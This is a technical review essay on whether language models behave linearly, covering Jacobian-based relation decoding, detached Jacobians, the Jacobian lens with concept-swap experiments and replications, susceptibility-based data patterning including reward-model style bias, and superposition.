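Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that the model gets right. They call a prediction faithful if its highest-scoring token matches GPT-J's. In 48% of the relations, the predictions were faithful for more than half of the subjects. A linear regression fitted to eight examples did worse, so the derivatives contain information that eight pairs of inputs and outputs do not. But for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method made faithful predictions for more than 6% of companies, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69. The failures were concentrated in relations whose answers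 are names of people or companies.

Inverting the matrix also gives a way to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues add W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s, where o is the current final state and o′ is the final state for a guitarist. They use a low-rank version of the inverse because the exact one would amplify noise in directions that W shrinks almost to zero. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the forward predictions were faithful.

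Neither test requires the response to be proportional. In GPT-J, β was 2.25, and Hernandez and colleagues report that W on its own underestimates how much the final state changes. They attribute this to normalisation, but any saturating step would have the same effect. For example, if F(s) = tanh(s) and the two reference subjects are at s = −2 and s = 2, the slope at both is 0.071 and b is zero. With β = 1, the method then predicts 0.14 at s = 2, where the true value is 0.96. The sign is still right, so if positive values mean "trumpet" and negative ones "guitar", the averaged derivative always gives the right instrument. Moving from one subject to another therefore probably takes GPT-J well outside its linear range, even where the matrix gives the right word.

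A more serious objection is that the matrix may say little about the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write the prediction as

mean(F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ))

The average of F(sᵢ), which they call the anchor, is the same for every subject. They tested OLMo-3-7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The formula named 12 capitals when the anchor and the Jacobian term both came from "capital city". It also named 12 with the same anchor and the Jacobian term from "largest city", but none with the anchor alone. The anchor thus seems to specify the question, while the Jacobian term supplies the country. This division may differ for grammar. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Llama-7b, the averaged Jacobian without any constant handles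 relations between word forms nearly as well as the full formula.

If the Jacobian term mainly carries the subject, faithfulness should depend on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's representation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with Jacobians from the prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation. They applied these Jacobians to each subject and recorded how highly the result ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3-8B, reading the subject's state directly predicted faithfulness better than applying the Jacobians did.

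The dataset also inflates some scores because a match on the first token counts as success. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3-7B begins its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A formula that always produced "University" would therefore be 59% faithful without containing any facts about the people. Relations with few possible answers have a milder form of the same problem.

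### Reproducing one output exactly

Another method gives up on new inputs and aims for an exact account of one. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, later published as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes one matrix for each token of a given input, so that

y* = Σ Jᵢ⁺(x*) xᵢ*

Here x* is the whole sequence of embeddings, xᵢ* is the embedding of token i, and y* is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. To obtain the matrices, Golden runs the model normally but treats three quantities as constants when taking derivatives: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. In the many open models whose layers have no bias terms, each layer then only multiplies its input by fixed numbers. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian, after the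 programming command that excludes a quantity from the derivative.

The method works on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Golden divides the standard deviation of the reconstruction error by that of the output. The ratio is about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, so little more than rounding error remains. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. Normalisation is enough to cause this failure, because the ordinary Jacobian of RMSNorm maps the RMSNorm input to zero, while the version with a frozen divisor maps it to the full output.

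Golden then applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength, and finds that a few pairs dominate. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama-3.2-3B predicts "most", and the strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "one". Some of the input directions correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", while others have no clear connection with the prompt. This suggests only a few directions in each embedding matter for this prediction, although multiplying many matrices together tends to produce a few dominant directions even when their entries are random. Repeating the analysis on an untrained model would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

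The detached Jacobian reproduces an output but does not predict how that output responds to a perturbation, because the perturbation would also change the parts that Golden freezes. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies its input x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so freezing it gives a slope of 0.731. The true slope, which includes the change in the sigmoid, is 0.928.

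| | Output at x = 1 | Change when x rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.731 | 0.094 |
| Frozen slope times x, or times the change in x | 0.731 | 0.073 |
| True slope times x, or times the change in x | 0.928 | 0.093 |

The frozen slope gives the exact output but underestimates the change by 22%, while the true slope gets the change nearly right but the output wrong. Making the perturbation smaller barely helps, because the frozen slope's error stays near 21% as ε approaches zero. At x = −1.5, the frozen slope even has the wrong sign (0.18, when the true slope is −0.04). Freezing the attention weights causes a similar problem, because the matrices don't account for a perturbation making a head attend to a different token.

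A ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous, so its ordinary Jacobian times the input equals the output. Within a linear region, the same Jacobian also predicts every response exactly. Golden's idea comes from this case, but in a transformer, reconstructing the output and predicting responses require different matrices. Golden states that the reconstruction holds at the chosen input and fails in its neighbourhood. "Locally linear" in the paper's title therefore does not have its usual meaning of close to linear around a point.

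Exact reproduction is also weak evidence about mechanism, because it is easy to achieve. For any nonzero input x* and any output y*, the rank-one matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² maps x* exactly to y*. The detached Jacobian is informative because it is derived from the model's own attention weights and gates. It shows what each token contributed, given where each head attended and which units were active. In a forum comment, Golden argues that the matrices' exactness makes them effective for steering, or adding vectors to activations to change what the model writes. Steering may well work, but exactness is no reason to expect it to, because the added vector changes the attention weights and gates from which the matrices were derived.

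### Averaging over a thousand texts

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses ordinary derivatives and averages them over unrelated contexts. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and wanted to find out which words an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

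J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer stream at position t′. The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the matrix that converts final states into logits. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle-layer activation as if it were a final one.

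Each token also gets a vector, the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives what this vector means. Since the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, the vector is the direction that raises the token's score most steeply, to first order, on average across contexts. (The derivation folds the fixed scale factors of the final normalisation into W_U.)

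The lens averages gradients across contexts, which keeps the components they share and cancels the rest, even where the rest is larger. Suppose a token's gradient is (1, 3) in one context and (1, −3) in another. The average is (1, 0), and a small step of length ε in that direction raises the token's score by ε in both contexts. A step of the same length along either context's own gradient would raise the score in that context by about 3.2ε. Attribution patching uses the gradient on a single prompt, so it keeps both components.

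The lens often produces words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" at the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the model outputs "8". For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it gives 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

These readings need independent support, because the lens multiplies a derivative by a whole activation. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the lens also drops the anchor from the Taylor expansion. Luick's exponents held for perturbations up to about a tenth of a vector's length, and the product Jh extrapolates ten times further. The result ranks directions but cannot predict the output, and testing whether the model uses those directions requires intervention.

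### Exchanging one concept for another

In the main intervention, Gurnee and colleagues swap an activation's coordinates along two token vectors, such as those for "spider" and "ant", and leave everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. If V is the matrix with these vectors as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the coordinates of the activation h are c = V⁺h. After the "spider" and "ant" coordinates are swapped, Sonnet 4.5 answers a two-step question with "6" instead of "8". On 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

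Swapping the animals takes effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model apparently uses the animal to look up the number. If the vector for "ant" simply contained some "6", both swaps should work at the same layers.

The directions account for surprisingly little of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation as a sum of a few token vectors with non-negative coefficients, usually at most 25, and call the set of all such sums the J-space. The share of variance it explains, beyond what equally many random vectors would, never exceeds 10%. They then compute vectors for concepts by another method, averaging activations, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. In one test the model thinks of an item in a category and names it, and in the other it answers a two-step question:

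| Vectors swapped | Naming an item: target among top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect comes mostly from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

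The naming test is partly circular, since the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. It also rescales both parts to the same length. The J-space part has only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, so it is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, and rescaling boosts it fourfold relative to the remainder. The test therefore measures gain per unit of length, not how much each part normally contributes. A related experiment weakens this second objection. When Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept and asked the model what it noticed, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. The two-step questions are better evidence than either experiment, because the swapped concept is not the word the model outputs.

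These swaps are not small perturbations, so their success does not show that the model's response is proportional to the size of the change. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6 through whatever nonlinear lookup the later layers perform. The derivative only identifies where to intervene. In a broader test on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. As in relation decoding, an averaged derivative needed a larger step than the activations suggested.

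### What the average misses

Some of what the model represents never passes through these directions. Sonnet 4.5 answers "Gabriel García Márquez" when it is given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in its language. When Gurnee and colleagues swap "Spanish" for "French", it answers "Victor Hugo". But if it only has to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish after the same swap. They conclude that the J-space is used for reports and flexible reasoning, much as neuroscientists' "global workspace" is supposed to be in the brain, while routine processing bypasses it. In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath reports that in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the part of a concept vector outside the J-space still has causal effects even when the model denies noticing it.

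The lens also has only one vector per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how they are related. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack such concepts or the averaged derivative fails to find them.

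In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work, suggests why derivatives should help. He compares the lens with linear regression from middle-layer to final states. Regression finds whatever tends to follow when the model processes "basketball", including associations that later layers add. He argues that an infinitesimal increase in "basketball" is too small to trigger that further processing, so the derivative reflects only what is already there. He is right that an infinitesimal change does not cross thresholds, but a derivative still includes the first-order effect of every later unit that is already active. If a circuit linking basketball to Chicago is running in some context, the Jacobian there contains the link. The lens therefore relies on averaging across contexts to dilute such links, and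 averaging will not remove a link that is active in most of them.

### Attempts to reproduce the lens

With two junior colleagues, Nanda built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They reproduced the core findings, though some effects were weaker. Swaps had a small positive effect on what the model reported, and the lens found English intermediates when the model worked in other languages. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks the cause could be a weaker model or their own mistakes. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that their questions were too easy, because the model may connect pairs such as France and Paris by simple vector addition. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the evidence that the lens finds real intermediate steps comes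 mainly from Claude models, which outsiders cannot inspect.

*JLence*, a from-scratch reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters, compared the Jacobian with the measured effect of small finite perturbations. The two agreed to within about 1% to 2%, so the fitted slope and the gradient, which can differ in principle, were nearly equal in this check.

The Jacobian lens failed clearly on the smallest models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts by how highly each ranked the token the model was about to output. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, where it should have an advantage. The implementation passed a strict numerical check, and increasing the data from 30 sequences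 to 150 changed little. However, neither test measured how well the lens finds hidden intermediate steps, which is its main purpose, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

A few extreme positions can distort a mean of Jacobians, so excluding them may change the lens a lot. In the same experiment, leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Nanda's group also skipped the first four tokens, whose activations are abnormally large.

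### Are deep networks "almost linear"?

Matrices can decode facts, and adding certain vectors to an activation can change a model's answer. These results lend support to a broader claim that deep networks are "almost linear", which combines two ideas. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction, so an activation is roughly a sum of concept vectors. The second is that the map from input to output is close to linear. The first idea concerns how activations encode information, and it does not imply the second.

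Suppose an activation contains two features, a and b, each 0 or 1 and each along its own direction. A linear readout recovers both perfectly. The next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. If this were a linear function plus a constant, its values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) would have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the sums are 1 and 0. At (0, 0) the derivative is zero in every direction, so a perturbation analysis there would not reveal that the unit exists.

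High linearity scores between neighbouring layers are also easy to misread because, as with the one-step predictions for recurrent networks, most of the state carries over unchanged. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, copying the stream scores 99% for linearity, however nonlinear the layer is.

Gurnee and colleagues give a direct example of linear representations with a nonlinear map between them. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, and varied the weight from 0 to 1. They measured how far each layer's activation moved along the line between its values for the two pure inputs. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to the weight. From about 38% of the way through the network, where each country has its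 own direction, the activation stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some intermediate weight.

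## The view that linear response belongs to averages over trained networks

When Gurnee and colleagues blended two countries' embeddings, the activations switched abruptly from one country to the other. If many slightly different networks each switched at a different blend, their average would change gradually. Averaging is also why physicists can treat a magnet's response to a weak field as proportional, although each atomic spin in a simple model can only flip. Baker and colleagues apply the idea to language models in a 2026 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

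Baker and colleagues perturb the training data instead of an activation. Luick kept the weights fixed and compared two runs on the same text, while Baker and colleagues ask how the weights would tend to move if the training data contained, for example, slightly more computer code. They track an average over many weight settings close to the trained ones. The strength of the perturbation, h, is the fraction of the data that they replace, and the response is the change in that average. This method doesn't require any single run of the network to respond linearly, and a network that responds linearly to small changes in its activations may still respond nonlinearly to changes in its training data.

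### The local posterior and the susceptibility

Write w* for the trained weights and L(w) for the loss, the average of −log p over the correct next tokens. Baker and colleagues assign each weight setting w a probability

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

and call this distribution the local posterior. Here n is a number of data points and β an inverse temperature, but only their product matters. A larger nβ concentrates the distribution on settings with low loss, and a larger γ keeps it closer to w*.

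An observable φ is any number that depends on the weights. To study one component C, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues freeze all other weights at their trained values and use φ_C = L(w) − L(w*), the rise in loss when only C's weights vary. The average rise multiplied by nβ estimates the local learning coefficient, which measures how many weights effectively matter. If γ is negligible, a weight whose loss is proportional to w² contributes ½, however steep the parabola, and one whose loss is proportional to w⁴ contributes ¼.

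Now replace a fraction h of the training distribution q with another distribution q′, such as code from GitHub. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh  at h = 0

Measuring this directly would mean sampling two posteriors and subtracting two noisy averages. An identity makes the second posterior unnecessary. The loss on the mixed data is L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Mixing in the new data therefore multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), after which all probabilities have to be rescaled so that they sum to 1. To first order in h, the two steps together multiply p(w) by 1 − nβh(ΔL(w) − ⟨ΔL⟩). Averaging φ with these new probabilities gives

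⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL in the original posterior, so χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice* that the new data move probability from weight settings with above-average ΔL to those with below-average ΔL, which changes the average of φ only if φ varies together with ΔL.

### A check on one weight

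For a network with a single weight w, a loss of ½λw² − haw on the mixed data, and γ = 0, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean ha/λ and variance 1/(nβλ). The average weight therefore shifts by a/λ per unit of h. The covariance formula gives the same result: with φ = w and ΔL = −aw, χ = a/(nβλ), and multiplying by nβ to undo the factor in the definition gives a/λ. With λ = 4, a = 2 and nβ = 30, the variance is 1/120 and χ is 1/60, and both calculations give a shift of 0.5 per unit of h.

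In this example the average weight is proportional to h, however large h is. The effect of averaging is clearer for an observable with a threshold, such as φ, which is 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight with the lowest loss, ha/λ, crosses the threshold at h = 0, so its φ jumps there and has no linear range. The average of φ is the probability that w is positive, which rises smoothly from ½. The rise stays within 10% of the linear prediction until the average weight has moved by about 0.8 standard deviations, at h ≈ 0.15 for the numbers above.

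The average's linear range is proportional to 1/√(nβ), so raising nβ from 30 to 30 million makes it a thousand times narrower, at about 0.00015. The individual network has no linear range, and the width of the average's range depends partly on how broad an average researchers choose to take.

The observable φ_C behaves differently from both of these. In the one-weight example, it is ½λw². Its covariance with −aw is zero because shifting the mean in either direction raises the original loss. If the new data make the parabola steeper, with ΔL = ½bw², the susceptibility is −b/(2λ(nβ)²). Near a simple minimum, a component's susceptibility measures changes in the curvature of the loss but not a shift in the best weights.

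### Sampling and the response matrix

Baker and colleagues sample the posterior by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). In its standard form, each step is

w ← w − ½η(nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √η·ξ

where η is the step size, ξ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the gradient comes from a small batch of text. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the noise keeps the weights moving around the minimum. Baker and colleagues use nβ = 30, γ = 300, η = 0.001 and four independent chains of 200 draws. They record φ_C and ΔL at each draw and estimate their covariance.

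Because covariance is linear in ΔL, they can split a susceptibility into contributions from single tokens. If ℓ is the loss on token y after context x, the contribution is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

and averaging it over a dataset gives the susceptibility to that dataset. After subtracting each head's average, they interpret the sign. A negative value means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token, so the head seems to help predict it. They say that the head expresses the token. A positive value means that the head suppresses it. The sign can depend on context. In scientific papers, one head typically had a positive value for "to" as an English word and a negative one for the same token inside a LaTeX command.

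As a check, they compared averages of these contributions with susceptibilities they had estimated from whole datasets with 10% of the text replaced. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.79, close to the expected 10. This is good evidence that the estimates are consistent, but it does not show that the response stays linear up to h = 0.1. The averages and the susceptibilities are both covariances in the same unperturbed posterior, so they would agree even if the real response stopped being linear well below h = 0.1.

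The contributions form a response matrix, with one row per token and one column per component. Baker and colleagues computed it for a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They trained the model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset they used as a probe. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in each layer's matrix.

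| Component | Share of variance, first and second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings against word starts and spaces | All nearly alike |
| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Induction patterns against word endings | Induction circuit against all others |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Closing brackets against other tokens | Partly matches known bracket heads |

Earlier research, which removed heads one at a time, had identified this model's induction circuit, which consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first layer that supply them with information. The second layer's other six heads are multigram heads, which predict tokens from common short sequences, with or without gaps. In the second component, all five heads of the circuit had one sign and the remaining eleven heads had the other. Baker and colleagues found the circuit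 this way in all four models they trained independently.

The second component explains little of the variance, but its match with the circuit is unlikely to be luck. Eight heads can form two groups in 127 ways, and its signs gave the right grouping in both layers. The multigram heads also appeared to suppress induction patterns, so the two kinds of head may have opposing effects on repeated text.

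The estimator may account for part of the first component's dominance. Baker and colleagues freeze all weights outside the head when they average φ_C and φ_CΔL, but let the whole network vary when they average ΔL alone. The estimate is therefore an ordinary covariance within the head plus a term that depends partly on how the token's loss changes when the whole network varies. That change is the same for every head, so it adds a common pattern to all columns of the matrix. Also freezing those weights when averaging ΔL alone would show how much of the first component comes from this choice.

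Per-token susceptibilities were also nearly uncorrelated with the change in loss after setting a head's output to zero. Baker and colleagues infer that susceptibilities contain new information. But the result also means that a susceptibility, which describes small variations in a head's weights, poorly predicts the effect of removing the head.

### 510 clusters in a larger model

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed a vector of susceptibilities, with one entry per attention head, for each of 780,000 tokens in context. After removing the pattern common to all heads, they connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for clusters with few outside connections, finding 510.

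Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, as are the bracket in "f(x)" and the one in "(a)" before a multiple-choice option. Other clusters contain different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

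Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by linearity. They break the distribution of next tokens into patterns, which they call modes, and write a token's susceptibility vector as a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. The weights depend only on the data, and the responses depend only on the model. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights and therefore similar susceptibility vectors. Nobody can compute the modes of real text directly, so the link between a particular cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

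Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. They warn against reading too much into this rate, since each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, which could lower the rate. But many clusters contain only occurrences of a single token, and a feature for that token could match the cluster even if the two methods found no other structure in common. A fairer comparison would also measure how often a feature matches groups of the same token that are not close together in susceptibility space.

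The clusters stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they searched the larger models afresh, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although these models presumably learned more patterns. They suggest that sampling and measuring distances are both harder in larger models. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to analyse all 384 attention heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter model at one point in training.

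### Choosing data to change the network

If the response matrix predicts how data affect structure, researchers should be able to invert it and find data that produce a structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this with the equation

dh = χ⁺dμ

where dμ is the desired change in the averages, χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the response matrix, and dh is the smallest change in the data that achieves dμ to first order. (The equation omits the constant nβ.) The inversion divides each pattern by the strength of its response. A unit change in a pattern with strength 10 needs a data shift of 0.1, but one with strength 0.1 needs a shift of 10. Structures that respond weakly to data therefore need large shifts, for which a first-order estimate is least reliable.

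Wang and Murfet first reweighted the training data of the 3-million-parameter model along the second component. Giving more weight to tokens on the induction side made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Both effects were in the predicted direction, although one could have guessed that more training on repeated sequences would speed up the circuit's formation.

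In a second experiment, whose result is harder to explain by intuition, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so ")(" satisfies just the second. In theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient, by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, a difference of ½ gives odds of 1,000 to 1. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, changed the data accordingly and retrained, and the share of models that learned each rule shifted. The most influential examples were strings that almost satisfied one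 of the rules.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, which they trained as a reward model. Reward models score answers according to human preferences, and developers use the scores to train other models. They often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when these are wrong. RM-Bench tests for this with pairs of answers. The better answer is longer or more formatted in Easy pairs, the worse answer is in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Wang and colleagues chose weights for the training data that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones.

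| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The gain on Hard pairs is similar to a rival method's best published gain of 13.2 points. The loss on Easy pairs is expected if the model relies less on style, because style no longer helps it there. Accuracy also fell slightly on the Normal pairs, where style gives no clue, so the model did not get better at judging content. A more detailed target, with separate losses for five subject areas, raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

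The same data weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, so developers can compute the weights once and reuse them. This transfer also suggests that the susceptibilities depend largely on the preference pairs, which makes them weaker evidence about the internal structure of any one model.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used retraining to test a prediction in a setting where h is a physical quantity. They trained a transformer on 16 × 16 grids, which they generated by filling each site with probability h and discarding any grid without a path of occupied sites from bottom to top. They computed the part of the susceptibility that comes from critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already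 seen. Because this part was positive for every h between 0.35 and 0.6, they predicted that sparser grids would teach the model about paths more effectively. Models retrained mostly on sparse grids did learn to produce paths sooner, and those retrained mostly on dense grids learned later. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly.

In a second experiment, a transformer learned to simulate colliding particles. Hitchcock and colleagues shifted the data towards states with larger collision forces and computed the susceptibility of the attention heads. This susceptibility changed from positive to negative when the error on colliding particles fell rapidly during training. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change, so detecting it required restricting the observable to the relevant component.

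### Sampler settings and the size of the shift

The sampler's settings affect what a susceptibility measures. Keeping γ in the one-weight example changes the shift from a/λ to a/(λ + γ/nβ), as if every weight had extra curvature of γ/nβ. In Baker and colleagues' settings, γ/nβ is 10, so a weight with λ = 0.1 would shift by about 0.1a per unit of h instead of 10a. The local posterior therefore greatly reduces the measured response in flat directions, where retraining could move the weights furthest.

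Lowering γ reduces this distortion but slows the sampler. With γ = 300 and a step size of 0.001, the weights in a flat direction stop depending on their starting point after about six steps. With γ = 3, this would take nearly 700 steps, more than the 200 draws in a chain. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of the settings is poorly understood. Hitchcock and colleagues did not test it systematically either, although they chose their settings using sampler checks that do not involve the susceptibility.

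The covariance also doesn't show how large a data shift can be before the response stops being proportional. Baker and colleagues replace 10% of the data so that w* is likely to remain near a minimum of the new loss, but their estimate is proportional to this percentage by construction. Sampling the posterior at h = 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and comparing the changes in ⟨φ⟩ with those predicted by χ, would measure the linear range. Successful retraining can't replace this comparison, because reweighting the data can move a model in the predicted direction even if the response is far from proportional. The sizes of susceptibilities to different datasets are also hard to compare, because replacing 10% of the Pile with code may change the data much more than replacing 10% with web pages.

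### Does the average describe real training?

Ordinary training follows one path from a random start rather than sampling from a posterior, and it may settle in a solution far from the one a local average would suggest. Wang and Murfet call the match between the trained solution and the local average a hypothesis, and cite their retraining results as evidence for it. Those results and the ones on reward models and grids are the best answer to this objection, because they come from ordinary training runs rather than the sampler.

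Truong (2026) argues in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that measurements that predict how a network will respond to a change in training may not show whether two networks are in the same state. Truong counts two checkpoints (saved stages of training) as equivalent if they respond alike when training is perturbed and then continues. Truong tested one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. He tripled the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, for 200 steps, and after 500 steps compared the test loss with that of an unperturbed copy.

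The response was a stable property of a checkpoint. After the effects of individual training runs were removed, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the remaining variance, and random variation between repeated continuations accounted for the rest. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. Within a training run, fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and optimiser, together with the loss and the overall size of the weights, predicted the response better than the loss and weight size alone.

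Truong then used the measurements to match checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. This appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%, but when Truong shuffled the informative part of the measurements between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well. The measurements may therefore track changes within a run without providing a common scale for comparing runs. A weaker common scale may still exist, because the test could reliably detect only a signal nearly eight times stronger than the one in the real measurements.

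Truong did not test susceptibilities, so the result does not refute them. But it does apply to inferring similar internal states from similar susceptibility vectors, because vectors can contain the relevant information while the distances between them mostly reflect something else. Baker and colleagues' four training runs partly answer this concern, since the induction circuit stood out in all of them. This shows that the method finds the same module in independently trained networks, but not that two networks with similar response matrices would react alike to further training. Testing that would require computing response matrices for checkpoints from different runs, pairing the most similar ones, and applying Truong's perturbation to both checkpoints in each pair.

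## The view that trained networks suppress small perturbations

Averaging over many weight settings smooths out thresholds, so a susceptibility is weak evidence about whether any single network has them. Some researchers think thresholds are essential to how trained networks work. If a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, every activation contains some noise from unrelated concepts, and later layers have to remove this noise before it builds up. Those layers would also remove an experimenter's small perturbations, so the output would change substantially only once a perturbation passed a threshold.

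### Why a crowded network needs error correction

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks have more features (concepts with their own directions in activation space) than dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write an activation as

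a = Σ fₖφₖ

where φₖ is the direction of feature k, and fₖ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Only a few features are present at a time. To read feature k, a later layer can take the dot product of a with φₖ. The result is fₖ plus interference, which comes from the small overlaps between φₖ and the directions of the other features present.

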